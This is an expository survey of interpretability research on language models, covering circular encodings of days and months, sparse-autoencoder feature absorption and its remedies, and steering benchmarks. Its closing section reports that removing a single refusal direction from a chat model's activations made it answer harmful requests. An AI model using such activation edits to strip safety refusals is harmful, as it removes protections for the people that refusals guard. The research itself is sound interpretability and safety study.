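The addition does use circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic, not 7 or 12. For instance, a position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit of the sum. So Llama-3.1-8B apparently uses the calendar circle to represent the month in the question, and does the arithmetic with the same mechanism it uses for plain sums. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral may still do the calculation by rotation.

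### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. This definition covers three types of feature:

| Type | Values | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | one, present or absent | none | the Eiffel Tower |
| Hierarchical | separate | path through a tree | kinds of animal |
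| Continuous | a line, a circle or a region | difference, angle or similar | years, hues, places |

They then ask how distances between values relate to distances between activations, scaled to length 1. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of two activations depends only on the distance d between the values, as some function g(d²) that falls as d grows. For small d this gives

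cosine ≈ 1 + g′(0) d²

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine, so nearby activations are about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path between the values

If a week is one full turn of a smooth circle of radius 1, each day covers a length of 2π/7, or about 0.90, along the circle. The length from Monday to Thursday is three times that, about 2.69, but the straight-line distance is only 1.95, so straight-line distances understate large differences on a curve.

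The authors tested the idea on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years in GPT-2. The hues appeared in the order of the colour wheel, though their spacing fitted the theory only weakly. For dates, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When the authors measured time as log(2019 − year), the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. GPT-2's release in 2019 gives some reason for the scale, but the authors introduced it only after even spacing had failed.

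The theorem requires a continuous path between a feature's values. For a feature with separate values, such as kinds of animal, the theory predicts only separate points. Whether the theory predicts a curve therefore depends on whether such a path exists, not on how specific the values are.

### What lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence of points between the days. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next one. Such intermediate points resemble Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday, and would favour a continuous curve over a polytope.

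Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did. They also had the model predict the hour in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so time of day has its own direction.

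Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations moved towards the centre of the ring along the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the activations for days at first looked widely scattered because the preceding words shift all seven days together. After the team subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

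This suggests that the days are the corners of a heptagon, with no continuous curve between them. In Mistral, however, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta's web sample contained only the names of days, so it couldn't have shown whether other words fall between them. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days are naturally separate values, so their result may not apply to a concept like colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs about colour and temperature change smoothly as activations move between known values.

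### Why ordered words form circles

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to the training text. They start from the same table of co-occurrence scores that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies. For months, a pair's score depends mostly on how far apart the two months are. If it depended only on that gap, every main axis of the word vectors would be a sine or cosine wave around the year.

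A week makes a smaller example. Suppose a day has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with days one step away, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. The wave that completes k cycles per week then has the eigenvalue

λₖ = 1 + 2 [0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

The variance is 1.35 for a wave that completes one cycle over the week, 0.54 for two cycles and 0.30 for three. Each wave has a sine and a cosine version, which together place the days around a circle. The slowest wave puts the days in calendar order and accounts for 62% of the total variance. The faster waves add bends in other dimensions, which researchers call ripples.

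If every pair among seven kinds of bird has the same similarity score, 0.27, the average for pairs of different days, then all six axes have the eigenvalue 0.73 and no plane holds more than a third of the variance. The two examples have the same number of values and the same average similarity, so the circle can only come from the order of the days.

In both examples, the seven vectors form a simplex with six dimensions. For the days, one plane dominates, so the simplex looks like a circle with small ripples. With the ripples included, a probe can give Tuesday a reading of 1 and every other day exactly 0, which is impossible on a flat circle. Whether a researcher reports a circle or a polytope may therefore depend on how many dimensions they keep. (Real birds are not all equally similar, and the hierarchy among them produces the splits that Nava and Wyart describe.)

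Years have an order but don't repeat, and they form an open curve. A straight line doesn't fit the statistics, though it would also preserve their order. Suppose the score of two years is e^(−gap/10), so that it fades over about a decade. Vectors with these inner products are 1.12 apart for a gap of 10 years and 1.41 apart for gaps of both 50 and 99 years. On a straight line, the distance for 50 years would be five times the distance for 10. The curve has to keep turning into new dimensions for the distances to level off.

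The predicted shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of larger language models. In the Wikipedia vectors, the months still formed a circle after the co-occurrences between them were removed, because other words also vary with the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

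### Six dimensions for 150 counts

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a curve can be mistaken for a single direction if the probe's accuracy is the only evidence.

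According to the paper, keeping 150 positions on a line far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise would require very long vectors for the largest counts. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors stay at similar lengths.

### Order or specificity

The shape of the encoding doesn't seem to change as calendar units get smaller, as it should if more specific concepts had less linear encodings. In Mistral, "winter" lies on the same loop as the months, although it is a broader period. The 365 dates of the year also form a loop in the OpenAI embeddings. These are two different models, but the results suggest that seasons, months and dates can all be positions on a loop.

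Order fits these cases better than specificity does, but ordered values don't always form a visible curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines several ordered quantities in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For the column number in a table, over 90% of the variance between averages lay along one line. Indentation in Python code needed two or three dimensions. The size of a number, measured in powers of ten, needed four or five, and its values showed no clear order along the main axes. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the shape is simplest when the model can work out the value from the token itself. The number of values may also matter, since the tables had only nine columns.

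In their results for nested brackets, one line again accounted for over 90% of the variance, but that figure can be misleading. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, so the line may do little more than separate depth 0 from all the other depths.

The methods also favour ordered concepts. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding and editing concepts with many values, notes that current curve-fitting methods work for days and years but not for animals, because they need to know which value comes next. Curves for kinds of animal are therefore unreported partly because of a lack of tests. A fairer test would compare the seven days with seven kinds of bird in the same model and layer, using equal numbers of examples, and measure how much of each set's variance its best-fitting plane captures. It should also include animals ordered by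 a property such as size. If order explains the curves, the plane should capture more of the variance for the days than for the birds, and the animals should curve along the dimensions that encode size.

### The case for calling circles linear

Many researchers would object that a circle is still linear, because it lies in a flat plane and a linear probe can identify each day of the week from it. Engels and colleagues agree, and explain that "not one-dimensionally linear" means only that the flat subspace has more than one dimension. On this view, the circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the broader claim that features are linear.

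Any finite set of points lies in some flat subspace, so finding one is informative only when it has few dimensions for the number of values, such as two for seven days or six for 150 counts. The plane is also an approximation. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's circles of days and months in three dimensions, both rose and fell along the third.

Linear reading also gets harder as more points share a circle. With seven days, Monday's probe vector scores Monday 0.38 higher than Tuesday. The margin between neighbours falls to 0.13 with twelve months and 0.00015 with 365 dates, so even slight noise would make a probe confuse 1 July with 2 July. The ripples reduce this problem because the faster waves change more from one date to the next. For a concept with a single coordinate, such as the year, Karkada and colleagues calculate that a linear probe's squared error falls roughly in proportion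 to 1/r when it can use r of these axes. A probe limited to the two dimensions of the visible circle would miss most of the detail in the ripples.

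## Sparse autoencoders on parent and child concepts

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without naming a concept first. Researchers work out afterwards what each vector in its dictionary stands for. They found the weekday circles in GPT-2 this way. But when concepts form a hierarchy, training favours dictionaries in which the vector for a broad concept is inactive on some examples of that concept. The autoencoder can therefore make a broad concept seem present in only some of its examples, even when the model represents it as a single direction.

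### How an autoencoder splits up an activation

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into one number per dictionary vector:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and a latent is active if it is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary vectors in these amounts, x̂ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors. Training minimises

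|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation (Top-k), or the largest across a whole batch (BatchTopK).

*From Flat to Hierarchical* lists the assumptions behind this design: the model has many more concept directions than dimensions, only a few are present at once, and all the directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The right angles matter because the encoder computes all latents at once, each with a single inner product, so each active vector changes the readings of the latents whose vectors it overlaps. If 40 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are active at strength 1, their effects on any other latent's reading typically total 0.14, which a threshold can easily remove. But if just five of the active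 vectors have a cosine of 0.3 with that latent's vector, they produce a false reading of 1.5. Training can adjust W to cancel only some of these overlaps.

### Folding "animal" into "dog"

Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "animal" and (0, 1) represents what distinguishes dogs from other animals. These directions are at right angles, as Theorem 8 requires for a parent concept and the difference between the parent and its child. Dogs then have the activation (1, 1), and other animals have (1, 0).

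We want a dictionary with one latent for each direction, so that a dog activates both. But the autoencoder can also use (1, 1) as its dog vector. If its encoder then uses (1, −1) for the animal latent, that latent is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Dictionary | Animal latent on a dog | Dog vector | Active latents per dog |
|---|---|---|---|
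| Separate | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |

If 8% of tokens are about other animals and 2% are about dogs, the average penalty is 0.12λ for the separate dictionary and 0.10λ for the absorbed one. (If every dictionary vector must have length 1, the dog latent has to be 1.41 instead of 1, but the absorbed penalty is still only 0.108λ.) Training therefore favors a latent for "animal, except dogs". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that the penalty falls steadily as more of the parent moves into the child's vector, so training can reach the absorbed dictionary without the penalty ever rising.

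The model's own encoding hasn't changed. A linear probe along (1, 0) still gives 1 for every animal, including dogs. The sparsity penalty causes the gap in the animal latent, so the gap isn't evidence that "animal" has a complex encoding.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, because it is a broad concept with known members. "Starts with S" is the parent, and each word that starts with S is a child. They trained linear probes for the 26 letters on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with latents from published autoencoders for the same model. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

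Latent 6510 in an autoencoder for layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them but inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, 1085, was active on variants of "short". Its vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". When the team subtracted the S direction from the latent's vector first, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction for "short" as it does for other words, but the autoencoder includes that direction in the latent for "short" instead of representing it with latent 6510.

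The absorption rate is the share of such cases among the words the probe gets right. A word counts if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the spelling. This undercounts absorption because it leaves out words on which the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token. Every autoencoder the team tested showed absorption, including some for Llama and Qwen models.

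They also reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered each feature exactly when the features were independent. When one feature (the child) could appear only with another (the parent), the autoencoder absorbed the parent. Weaker absorption occurred even when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, increases as autoencoders get wider and sparser. A wider dictionary has more room for latents as specific as "short". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. It also measures partial absorption, meaning how much of the parent's direction comes from latents other than the main ones.

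Some researchers use the same word for the opposite loss. For Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, absorption means that the children disappear into one shared parent vector. Suppose k children are active at once, each with an individual part of length α. Coding them separately costs kλ in penalties. Using only the parent's vector costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the missing individual parts. The parent alone is cheaper when

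λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.11 for ten. With one active child it is infinite, so using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. A noun usually names one kind of animal at a time, which limits how far this theory applies to taxonomies. Zhang and colleagues still found the predicted pattern in the dictionaries of autoencoders for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns from WordNet. But adding a child's direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely by the same median amount as adding the parent's direction, so the intervention can't distinguish parent directions from child directions.

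### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-known remedy. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the animal latent. If that latent does not activate on dogs, the small dictionary reconstructs a dog as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it does activate, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. As long as the sparsity penalty is small enough, absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

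The small dictionary can also distort the broad concept. When a fifth of the animals are dogs, the single vector that best rebuilds all the animals is tilted about 13° from (1, 0) towards dogs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe a general form of this problem, in which a dictionary too small for all the concepts learns mixtures of them.

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its latent for female names still responded to both.

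They then trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest of the five nested dictionaries had 2,048. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

So a small loss in reconstruction removes most of the absorption. Training took about 50% longer.

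Matryoshka autoencoders also did much better on two tests of whether a researcher can remove one concept without disturbing others. That result is now weaker evidence, because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at some settings the scores on both tests got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin advises against using either test. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so it doesn't affect the first row of the table.

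Matryoshka autoencoders recovered known features well in one test on artificial data but not in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known directions, most of them arranged in trees. Matryoshka latents matched the true features better than those of any other design, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested Matryoshka and two other designs on different artificial data. All three explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

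The nested loss also sorts concepts by how much error they remove rather than by how broad they are. Common concepts remove more error than rare ones. First letters are very common, so they easily qualify for the smallest dictionary, but a broad and rare category such as reptiles might not.

### Taking out one vector at a time

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Valérie Costa and colleagues change the encoder instead. They start from a property they call conditional orthogonality, which requires dictionary vectors from different levels of a hierarchy to be at right angles but lets vectors on the same level overlap. The vector for "dog", which again means the step from "animal" to "dog", must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal" but may be similar to the one for "wolf". Overlap is unavoidable in a large hierarchy because perpendicular levels have to divide the available dimensions, and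 the vectors on a level with more concepts than dimensions can't all be at right angles to each other.

The repeated subtraction in their encoder is matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It keeps a residual r, the part of the activation that it hasn't yet explained, and starts with r = x. At each step it

1. computes the inner product of r with every dictionary vector,
2. picks the vector d with the largest one,
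3. adds d · r to that vector's latent, and
4. replaces r with r − (d · r)d.

Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "wolf" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). An activation with 2 units of "animal" and 1 of "wolf" is then (2, 0.6, 0.8).

| Step | Animal | Dog | Wolf | Subtracted | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 × animal | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 × wolf | (0, 0, 0) |

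The false reading of 0.6 for "dog" disappears once the encoder subtracts "wolf". An ordinary encoder using the same three vectors for its readings would need a threshold to suppress the false reading.

After each step, the residual is at right angles to the vector just removed. Since d has length 1,

d · (r − (d · r)d) = d · r − (d · r)(d · d) = 0

The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest vector removed. Take a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 1). The encoder first removes 3a, which leaves (0, 1), and then 0.8b, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36). This second residual is perpendicular to b but not to a. The encoder also picked a and b in a row although they aren't perpendicular, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the selected vectors are perpendicular to one another. In practice, the team found that residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the vectors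 removed so far.

### A tree with twenty concepts

The researchers tested the encoder on an artificial tree adapted from the Matryoshka paper. It has 11 parent concepts, three of which have three children each. A child can appear only with its parent, and never with a sibling. The researchers varied the cosine similarity between siblings from 0 to 0.9 and used two errors to compare the learned dictionaries with the true one. The "flat" error measures how far similarities within a level are from their true values. The "hierarchical" error measures overlap between levels, which should be zero.

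Ordinary and BatchTopK autoencoders had a low flat error but a high hierarchical one, because they absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka autoencoders had a low hierarchical error but a high flat one, because they usually kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from each other. The tilt described above could explain why the siblings diverged. If the parent's vector already contains a little of each child, a child's vector has to subtract its siblings' share. Matching pursuit recovered the whole dictionary when the siblings had a cosine of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the similarities between siblings only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels apart but no longer recovered the similarities.

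The comparison isn't quite even. The other autoencoders had to match the true average of 1.36 active concepts, while the matching-pursuit encoder could keep selecting vectors until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct or it stopped picking new ones. Absorption would therefore have helped it less.

### In what sense a child is non-linearly accessible

The paper argues that matching pursuit finds features that are "nonlinearly accessible", although each step is only an inner product and a subtraction. The nonlinearity comes from choosing which vector to subtract. For all activations where the encoder picks "animal" first, the second set of readings is the same linear function of the activation. For activations where it picks "plant" first, the function is different but still linear. The encoder is therefore piecewise linear, and a feature is nonlinearly accessible if no single linear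 reading works across all the pieces, even though the activation is still a sum of dictionary vectors.

Hierarchy alone doesn't produce such features. When a child's vector is perpendicular to its parent's, subtracting the parent doesn't change the child's reading, which is why the reading for "wolf" is 1 at both steps in the table. Subtraction changes only the readings of vectors that overlap the one removed. For example, subtracting "wolf" removes the false reading of "dog". So under conditional orthogonality, subtraction helps to tell siblings apart, but a child can be read without first subtracting its parent.

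Even sibling concepts need a non-linear readout only when there are more dictionary vectors than dimensions. The artificial tree has 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, and its vectors remain linearly independent at every level of similarity tested, so a linear probe could read each concept without error. The ordinary autoencoders failed on that tree because of their training objective, so their failure is not evidence that specific concepts are encoded non-linearly.

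### Images, captions and a very small language model

Most of the paper's tests on real networks used image models. At the same number of active latents, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained more of the variance than other autoencoders in all four models tested: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more overall, but the ones it used together for one input overlapped less. Its error also kept falling with more steps, whereas Top-k autoencoders could get worse when they used more latents than in training.

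CLIP places images and captions in a shared space. On a set of captioned photographs, ordinary autoencoders learned latents that mostly responded to either images or text, while many matching-pursuit latents responded to both. Costa's team suggests that matching pursuit's first steps remove content specific to images or text, leaving the shared content for later steps.

None of these tests includes a known hierarchy, so they don't show that the method recovers parents and children from a real network. The paper doesn't test this on its only language model, which has four layers and about a million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. For this model, the team measured reconstruction, the overlap between vectors, and how varied the combinations of active latents were, but not absorption.

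### Results on larger language models

Others have since run the missing tests, and matching pursuit did badly. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) found that matching pursuit latents were clearly worse than those of ordinary autoencoders for classifying text, and seemed very prone to absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared designs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but was significantly worse than an ordinary Top-k autoencoder on absorption, even though it might have been expected to solve that problem.

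The dog example suggests a reason. Suppose the dictionary contains "animal" as (1, 0) and an absorbed dog vector, (0.71, 0.71). On a dog, (1, 1), the inner products are 1 and 1.41, so the encoder picks the dog vector, which leaves no remainder for "animal" to encode. The algorithm does nothing to prevent absorption, and if the number of steps is limited, as it was on GPT-2, absorbed vectors save a step on every dog.

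Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found another problem in their artificial data. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the vectors overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its latents matched the true features less well, because it used accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. This weakens an argument from the image experiments, where better reconstruction was taken as indirect evidence of features that a linear encoder can't reach. Matching pursuit also gave the best reconstruction on the artificial data, where every feature is a direction by construction.

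Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), each top-level latent has its own small dictionary, which contributes only when that latent is active. Cao and colleagues assign every latent below the top level a parent, force it to zero whenever the parent is inactive, and let training move unused latents to new parents. A child therefore cannot replace its assigned parent. Their autoencoder did about as well as a Matryoshka autoencoder on absorption and had better reconstruction.

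Two latents can be active together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was always active when another latent responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only faintly active on those words, but a test that counts any activation above zero accepts the pair. They therefore also require the vectors of both latents to align with a probe trained to detect the child. Far more pairs met both requirements in their tree than in other autoencoders, though some still failed. The tree also had many latents that were never active.

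Their loss function encourages this alignment, so their design has an advantage on this measure. The probe also learns from the child latent's activity rather than from an outside hierarchy such as WordNet, so a pair can pass even if the supposed parent is only related to the child and not broader.

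## Steering and detecting concepts with many values

Researchers who want to make a model talk about animals, or to flag harmful requests, have to choose a shape to represent the concept, such as a single direction, a flat subspace or a curve. *MAxBench* compares these shapes for steering, and research on refusal, harmful requests and deception shows how well they work for detection. Simple shapes work surprisingly well for both, provided they are in the right place.

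### Drawing points from a shape

The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word. The researchers removed the last word, gave the sentences to four models, and recorded each model's activation just before it would predict the missing word. They also held out some values, or a whole category such as birds, to test whether a method could recover the concept from incomplete data.

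Ten methods turn the activations into a shape. Two find a single direction. One takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the other, ReFT-r1, trains a direction for both detection and steering. Five find an affine subspace, each with a different technique: principal component analysis, factor analysis, a linear probe, a probe that favours few dimensions, or the differences between the average activations for each value. Of the remaining three, one uses vectors from a sparse autoencoder, one uses a single cluster from a statistical model of general text, and one fits a smooth curve through the average activations for each value.

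An affine subspace contains the points

s = b + Lq

where the offset b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are perpendicular directions, and q is a list of coordinates. The researchers draw q at random and mix the resulting point into the model's activation h while the model answers an unrelated question:

h ← (1 − α)h + αs

With α = 0.75, for example, an activation of (−2, 0) and a sampled point of (4, 1) combine to give (2.5, 0.75). The edit replaces three quarters of the whole activation, including whatever it contained about the question. This may be why answers with more of the concept tended to follow the instruction less well.

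A language model then gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it mentions the concept, is fluent and answers the question. The first grade measures exclusivity, since a good shape should produce only animals. A fourth score, also out of 2, measures completeness, and is high if the answers are spread evenly over individual animals and over categories such as mammals and birds. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one low score reduces it a lot. A method that always produces fluent, relevant sentences about lions might score 2, 2, 2 and 0.2, which gives 0.62 overall.

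### Subspaces, directions and prompts

The four models are two sizes of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. These are the final scores, averaged over the concepts:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Affine: differences between values | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Affine: factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
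| Affine: principal components | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Affine: low-rank probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Affine: linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Cluster from general text | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Direction: difference of averages | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Direction: ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random points around the average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

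The affine subspaces worked better than both single directions in every model, and the choice among the five methods for finding the subspace made little difference. But in the three larger models, prompting the model to talk about animals worked better than any edit. Steering did better only in the smallest model, which often failed to follow the instruction. Prompting is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants a capable model to mention a topic.

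The benchmark's results suggest that concepts with many values don't need many dimensions, despite the advantage over single directions. The researchers tried subspaces with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and the affine methods' scores barely changed. A line with the right offset can therefore do almost as well as a 16-dimensional subspace. Both single-direction methods lack this offset because their lines pass through the origin.

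### Why the offset matters

Suppose mammals have the activation (4, 1), birds have (4, −1), and unrelated words lie near (0, 0). Three different lines could represent the animals.

The difference between the averages for animals and other words points along (1, 0). The line through the origin in this direction passes through (4, 0), halfway between mammals and birds, but misses both groups. The difference between mammals and birds lies along (0, 1), but the line through the origin in that direction stays at least 4 units from either group. Adding the offset (4, 0) shifts this second line to the points (4, q), so it passes through both groups.

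Park's theory of hierarchies predicts this arrangement because it puts the vector for "animal" at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". The offset makes the model talk about animals, and the position along the line determines which kind.

When the researchers removed the offset from the affine subspaces, scores fell in all four models. The comparison with single directions is less fair, because the benchmark draws coordinates from a normal distribution centred on zero. Half the points on a line through the origin, such as (−4, 0), therefore lie on the wrong side. In ordinary steering, a researcher would choose the right sign and add the vector. The researchers also tried adding, but the answers were often limited to a few values of the concept.

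The last row of the table gives results for the offset without any chosen directions. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the average animal activation scored 1.39, well above the single directions. In the other models they scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so being near the average is not enough in those models. Random noise in thousands of dimensions may move an activation into regions the model doesn't normally use. Sampling from a random subspace with the same offset and number of dimensions would show more clearly how much the chosen directions contribute.

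The recovered subspaces contain more than the examples used to find them. With factor analysis, the answers from Gemma-3-1B included 72 mentions of animals that were not in the data. But a good score doesn't prove that the values share a structure, because in Gemma-3-27B a control set of unrelated nouns such as "door", "rain" and "bread" scored higher than some real concepts.

### A curve through the week

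The benchmark tests curve fitting only on days of the week, in three of the models. The curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, 1.71 in Llama and 1.73 in Qwen. Its average of 1.79 matched that of a flat subspace from factor analysis, but the curve had an advantage because it used all seven days, while the subspaces came from incomplete sets. When the researchers withheld some days from the curve as well, its average fell to 1.72. The curve beat prompting only in Gemma-3-27B.

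So sampling from a flat subspace works nearly as well as sampling from a curve, even for days of the week, whose circular arrangement is well established. A curve is more useful for moving in order from one value to the next, which this benchmark doesn't test.

### Context moves each word differently

A steering vector makes the same change to every activation. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined whether changing the context also changes every word's activation in the same way. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by w." For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral sentence from the activation in each of the other five.

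These shifts differed from word to word. Across models and layers, the main direction of variation explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so this figure leaves out any shift that all the words share. That shared shift appears to be large, because the words' shifts were typically 38° to 50° from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. At those angles, a single vector along the average direction captures roughly 40% to 60% of the squared length of a typical shift.

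For example, suppose a sentence about feelings shifts "hammer" by (2, 1) and "justice" by (2, −1). Adding the average shift, (2, 0), to each word reproduces the shared part of the change but misses the part specific to that word.

The specific part has some structure. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Hu and colleagues could also predict a held-out word's shift in one model much better than chance by finding words that shifted similarly in another model. They argue that steering with one vector discards this structure. But they didn't steer any models, so it is unclear how much the missing part affects the output.

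### From one refusal direction to several

Refusal became the standard example of a concept that one direction can control. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations made it answer harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They computed the direction in the usual way, by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

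*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many directions strengthen refusal, and that they form cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with no negative coefficients, so it includes 2b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂.

A cone alone does not show that refusal needs five dimensions, at least when the evidence comes from adding vectors. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction p in later layers. Adding any vector with a positive inner product with p would then strengthen refusal. We can choose five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of about 0.45 with p, and adding any positive combination of them would also strengthen refusal.

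*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them had a similar effect on how often a model refused, and the main difference was in the wording. A direction from incomplete questions made the model express confusion, while one from safety prompts made it warn about harm.

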